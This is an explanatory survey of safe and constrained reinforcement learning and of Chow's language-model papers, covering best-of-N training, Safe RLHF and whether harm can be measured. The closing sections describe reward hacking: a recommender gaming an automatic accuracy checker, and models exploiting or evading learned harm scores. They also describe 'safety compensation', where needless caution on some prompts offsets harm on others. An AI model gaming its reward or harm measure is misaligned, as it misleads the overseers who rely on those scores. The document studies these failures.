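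### Independent tests

In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) tested action projection on 12 tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym. Three simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, had to reach goals or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The table averages the results over each robot's four tasks. "Unsafe" is the share of policies during training that broke the constraint, and "return" is the final reward as a share of what an unconstrained algorithm earned.

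| Robot | Lagrangian method | Action projection | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 53% unsafe, 54% return | 56% unsafe, 31% return | 10% unsafe, 39% return |
| Car | 54% unsafe, 39% return | 43% unsafe, 28% return | 2% unsafe, 38% return |
| Doggo | 56% unsafe, 4% return | 0% unsafe, under 1% return | 0% unsafe, under 1% return |

On Point and Car, action projection was barely safer than the Lagrangian method and earned less reward. On Doggo, it was perfectly safe but made almost no progress on the task.

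Sikchi and colleagues' own barrier method uses the same Lyapunov check. It applies a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the allowance, rather than correcting actions that exceed it, and this leaves a margin for errors in the harm estimate. The barrier method's better results suggest that Chow's method is weakened more by how it enforces the check than by the check itself. Sikchi and colleagues also found that action projection and CPO were safe mostly because of backtracking, a rule for recovering from violations.

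This test is limited because Chow's code was not available, so Sikchi and colleagues had to write their own version, and because they had a rival method to promote. They also found a practical problem with the algorithm, which must store every earlier policy or train a new network to imitate the latest one, because each corrected policy depends on the one before it.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, object to how much computation the Lyapunov method requires. It has to solve a linear program at every step of policy evaluation, and the shortcuts that avoid this lose the theoretical guarantees. Their alternative estimates both the harm the agent has already done and the harm still to come, and keeps the sum within the budget.

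A brief search found no test of Chow's Lyapunov algorithms from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is for CPO, which stayed safe during training in the obstacle-avoidance test in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Improving on a baseline with an imperfect model

The Lyapunov method needs a harm budget, but the method in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) needs only a baseline policy, a known reward and a model built from past data. It aims to find a new policy that earns at least as much as the baseline even if the model is somewhat wrong.

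They first bound the error in the model's transition probabilities for each state and action. The bound shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly. With 100 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 16,000 observations of each action in each state to bring the error down to 0.1, on a scale where the maximum is 2. All the models within these bounds form a set Ξ of plausible models. If ρ(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under model ξ, the problem is:

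maximise over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ of { ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) }

The solution is the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline. This gain cannot be negative, because keeping the baseline gives a gain of zero. The new policy is therefore no worse than the baseline as long as the true model is in Ξ.

The usual test is stricter. It accepts a new policy only if its worst result under any plausible model beats the baseline's best result under any plausible model. Petrik and colleagues show what this can miss:

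| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 whichever model is true. The usual test still rejects it, because it compares the new policy's −9 under one model with the baseline's 10 under another, and the two models cannot both be true. The test would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself.

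The new formulation also allows a policy to improve on the baseline in some states and follow it in others, where the data are too limited to justify a change. Sometimes the best solution is to randomise. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

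However, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. It is hard because the worst model has to be the same for both policies. Even finding the worst model for one given new policy is NP-hard.

The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, because the baseline's reward is then the same under every plausible model. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes that these effects are known. The assumption is reasonable if the data come from running the baseline for a long time, but if it is false, the proof of safety no longer applies.

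They tested the algorithm on a simulated website, where the state described a customer's satisfaction and progress through the site. With little data, it improved on the baseline far more than the other methods, while a policy computed as if the model were accurate could be much worse than the baseline. The data came from random actions rather than from the baseline, so the algorithm did well even without the main justification for its assumption. It also did best in most cases on a second task, buying and selling energy with a battery, though that result is an average over only five runs.

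### Judging a policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation can avoid building a model of the transitions. The basic technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the policy that generated them. Each weight is a product of one factor per step, which makes it unstable. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about a million, so a few episodes can largely determine the estimate.

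Doubly robust estimators start with predicted values and use the weighted data only to correct the errors in those predictions. In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018), Chow, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Ghavamzadeh choose the predictions that minimise the variance of the final estimate, instead of those that fit the data best.

Chow also worked on DICE ("distribution correction estimation") estimators, beginning with *DualDICE* (2019). These replace the long product with a single ratio for each state-action pair, which is how often the new policy would reach that pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. *DualDICE* learns this ratio without knowing the policy that produced the data. But nobody can learn the effects of an untried action from old data, so a firm that wants to try one still needs a model, an experiment or a cautious fallback.

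## Language models and the limits of constrained training

Chow's papers on language models present ways to train them to solve problems in several attempts or to describe films, and none of these methods limits harm. Other groups have applied constraints and tail-risk measures to language models with some success, but their methods work only for measurable harm.

Chow came to language models through recommender systems, which he worked on at Google with Craig Boutilier. A recommender's action can be a long list of numbers describing an item, and the permitted items may change with the situation. In *CAQL* (2019), Ryu, Chow and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action and used integer programming to find the best permitted one. Their method often beat policy-based methods by a wide margin when the limits on actions were tight. In 2022, Chow, Boutilier and others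 built a dialogue system in which several specialised language models propose replies and a manager trained by reinforcement learning picks one. Chow also worked on compressing camera images into a few variables whose changes are roughly linear, which makes a system easier to control.

### Training for the best of several answers

Fine-tuning usually trains a language model to give one good answer, but many systems use best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Chow and colleagues argue that developers should train a model for the way they will use it.

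Training a model to succeed on a single try can conflict with training it to succeed within several tries. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, so it gets 50% right however often it tries. Another model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a single try. With four tries and a verifier that recognises correct answers, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Ordinary training favours the first model, even if users can let the model try four times.

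Training for best-of-N is awkward because gradient methods need to know how the objective changes when the network's parameters move slightly, and picking the top-scoring answer gives no smooth formula for this. Chow and colleagues therefore use an approximation that Gui and others derived in 2024:

π_BoN(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(κ_N · Q(x, y))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_BoN(y|x) is the probability that best-of-N sampling returns it. Q(x, y) is the chance that y scores at least as high as a fresh answer from the same model, and κ_N grows with N. If κ_N is 3, selection favours an answer with Q = 0.9 over one with Q = 0.5 by a factor of exp(3 × 0.4), or about 3.3.

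The supervised version of the method uses expert answers to train the model, maximising the probability that the whole best-of-N procedure, rather than the model alone, returns the expert's answer. In each round, the model generates N answers and the verifier picks one. The update makes the expert's answer more likely and the picked answer less likely, with further terms for how each ranks against the model's other answers. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with distillation, which trains a model to match best-of-N quality with a single answer. A model trained by Chow's method still generates N answers each time it is used.

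The reinforcement-learning version needs a reward instead of expert answers. The verifier picks one of N answers, and the update makes that answer more likely if its actual reward is above average. A second term compensates for the verifier's mistakes. When the picked answer's reward is above average, it lowers the probability of any answers the verifier would have scored higher.

If answers are either right or wrong and the verifier is always correct, no approximation is necessary. For a problem the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its gradient is the gradient for a single try multiplied by N(1 − p)^(N−1). With N = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time, so training concentrates on hard problems.

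Chow and colleagues give one form of this update that learns only from correct answers and another that also uses wrong ones. In the second form, their formula adds the term for wrong answers, which gives the exact gradient, but their pseudocode subtracts it. Subtracting still pushes the model towards correct answers, but it gives hard problems even more weight. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, the weight is 19 times the exact value.

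### Results and follow-up work

Chow and colleagues report results for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on competition mathematics (MATH) and programming tasks (HumanEval). In the table, "pass@N" is the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is correct.

| Test | Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Best of 32, picked by a learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
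| MATH | pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval | pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Each row comes from a different version of the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8%. Training for the best of 32 also raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 22% to 26%, so the two aims did not conflict in this case.

The verifier was a major weakness. The original model produced at least one correct answer for 60.0% of the MATH problems, but the verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%. When the researchers set the model to give more varied answers, generating more of them eventually made the final choice worse, because the verifier had more chances to pick a bad answer that scored well.

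In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods on a coding model with 7 billion parameters. They trained with eight answers per problem and scored each answer by the share of tests it passed. Their adaptation of Chow's method improved single answers on all five sets of programming tasks, but when they kept the best of 128 answers, it scored slightly below the original model on four of the five. The adaptation is simplified and reuses each batch of answers for several updates, which Chow's derivation does not cover, so these results do not directly test his algorithm. Bagirov and colleagues also proposed a method that corrects for this reuse, and it beat the original model on all five sets.

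Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for success within eight tries (pass@8). Over five runs, its average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while its single-answer accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

Barakat and colleagues' explanation starts from the multiplier N(1 − p)^(N−1). On any one problem, it changes the size of the update but not its direction, so training for eight tries also helps with one try. But the same network has to solve every problem, and a change that helps with hard problems can hurt on easy ones. If the multiplier puts nearly all the weight on hard problems, average single-answer accuracy can fall. Single answers still matter, they point out, when time is short or no reliable verifier exists. They advise developers to check for this interference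 and be careful about training for many tries.

### Recommendations and embeddings

Three other papers use film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a film or a user.

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023), Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues taught a language model to describe a film from its embedding alone. An added component translates the embedding into a form that the model can process like a word. The main training method uses no reward, because the model imitates text that a larger model wrote about each film. Human raters gave its summaries 0.87 out of 1 for consistency with the plot, but gave its lists of similarities between two films only 0.37.

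Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to invent films that a particular user might like. A small model chose five changes to an existing film, and a larger model rewrote the description after each one. The reward was the user's predicted rating plus a bonus for differing from the three most similar existing films. The average reward was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the earlier embedding method, and 76% of raters thought the new film suited the user better than the original. But for films that already had high ratings, the changes lowered the score by about 5%. They suggest offering a new film only if it scores higher than the original, which resembles Chow's earlier requirement to do no worse than a baseline.

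In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write film recommendations. Its reward is a weighted sum of four automatic scores: factual accuracy (weight 2), fit to the user (1), relevance to the user's preferences (1) and appeal (0.1). A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The trained model scored 0.71 for factual accuracy, while a larger model with written instructions but no such training scored 0.57.

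### Whether these papers limit harm

The main training methods in these four papers include neither a harm constraint nor a risk measure such as CVaR. The penalty for moving away from the original model discourages all changes, whether harmful or not.

Best-of-N training is in one sense the opposite of risk aversion. Suppose one model's answers are worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, while another's are always worth 5. If the user keeps the better of two answers, the first model averages 7.5 and the second 5. CVaR for the worst half of outcomes is 0 for the first model and 5 for the second, which reverses the ranking. Jiang and colleagues deliberately use this connection in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), with a risk-seeking objective that lies between the average reward and the maximum.

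This makes sense for mathematics, where a wrong answer does little harm if the verifier rejects it, but it makes less sense if the verifier can accept a harmful answer.

In the recommendation paper, Jeong and colleagues also trained separate models on each of the four scores. The model trained only for accuracy scored 0.76 on that measure, while the one trained only for fit to the user scored 0.47. If the combined reward uses the same scales as the reported results, the second model would lose 0.58 points for its lower accuracy but gain more than 10 for its better fit. A weighted sum therefore allows a large loss of accuracy in exchange for better personalisation, whereas a constraint that set a minimum accuracy score would not.

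### The case for constraints

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main framework for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym. They argued that a designer can choose an acceptable level of harm more easily than guess the right penalty for it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using people's judgements of which answers are better. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained one model to predict each. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53% to about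 2.5%, and the chatbot had become more helpful. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text.

*Safe RLHF* enforces its limit with the Lagrangian method, so the chatbot may exceed the limit during training. This matters less for a chatbot than for a robot, because no user sees the harmful text that the chatbot produces in the laboratory. It would matter much more for an AI agent that learned by acting on real computer systems.

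A chatbot can also meet a limit on average harm while responding harmfully to some prompts, if it is needlessly cautious on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so caution on one prompt cannot make up for harm on another.

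In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) use CVaR to address rare but severe failures. They train a model to avoid toxic text, gradually concentrating on its worst-scoring answers. This is close to Chow's original use of CVaR, although a language model can cause many kinds of harm besides toxicity.

### Whether harm can be measured

All these methods need a numerical measure of harm, and alignment researchers have long argued that obtaining one is a large part of the problem. Chow's 2018 Lyapunov paper cites two of the best-known papers that discuss this, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

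In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues distinguish accidents that happen because the designer specified the wrong objective from those that happen while an agent is learning the right one. Constrained training mainly addresses the second kind. Their example of the first kind is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it work faster. The designer could penalise broken vases, but could not list every other kind of damage the robot might do. Amodei also co-wrote the 2019 paper in favour of constraints, and the two positions are compatible if constraints are meant only for known harms.

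Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned this problem into a set of tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In some of their simple environments, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Two standard learning algorithms earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score. A harm budget would solve these tests if the designer could add the missing part of the hidden score to the constraint, but the tests represent cases where the designer has failed to specify that part.

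Supporters of constraints can reply that nobody needs to define harm completely. *Safe RLHF* learns its measure of harm from human judgements, which can cover cases that a designer would not think to list. But a model may learn to exploit errors in the measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

Chow's own work offers some evidence of this. In the recommendation study, the model trained only for factual accuracy got the highest accuracy score from the automatic checker but the lowest from human raters, at 4.18 compared with 4.33 to 4.53 for the models trained on other scores. Jeong and colleagues say that this may be reward hacking and recommend combining several reward models, so that each limits how far the chatbot can exploit the others. That should help if the reward models make different mistakes, but not if they all miss the same problem. Chow and colleagues also suggest reward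 hacking as the likely reason that ordinary reinforcement learning against their mathematics verifier performed poorly.

A constraint on a learned harm score has the same weakness. Suppose the score detects 80% of harmful answers, never flags a harmless one, and the constraint allows at most 1% of all answers to be flagged. At that limit, 1.25% of answers are harmful. But during further training, the constraint limits only the harm that the score detects. If some undetected kind of harmful answer earns a higher reward, it can become more common without counting toward the limit.

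Some kinds of harm are harder to detect than others. People can usually recognise an insult or a dangerous instruction when they read it, so they can label examples and check a chatbot's answers afterwards. They find it much harder to tell whether a long computer program contains a subtle security flaw, or whether a plan will have bad effects months later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of training a system when some outcomes are impractical to evaluate often enough. In such cases, a developer can set a strict limit on harm and still not know whether the model has exceeded it.
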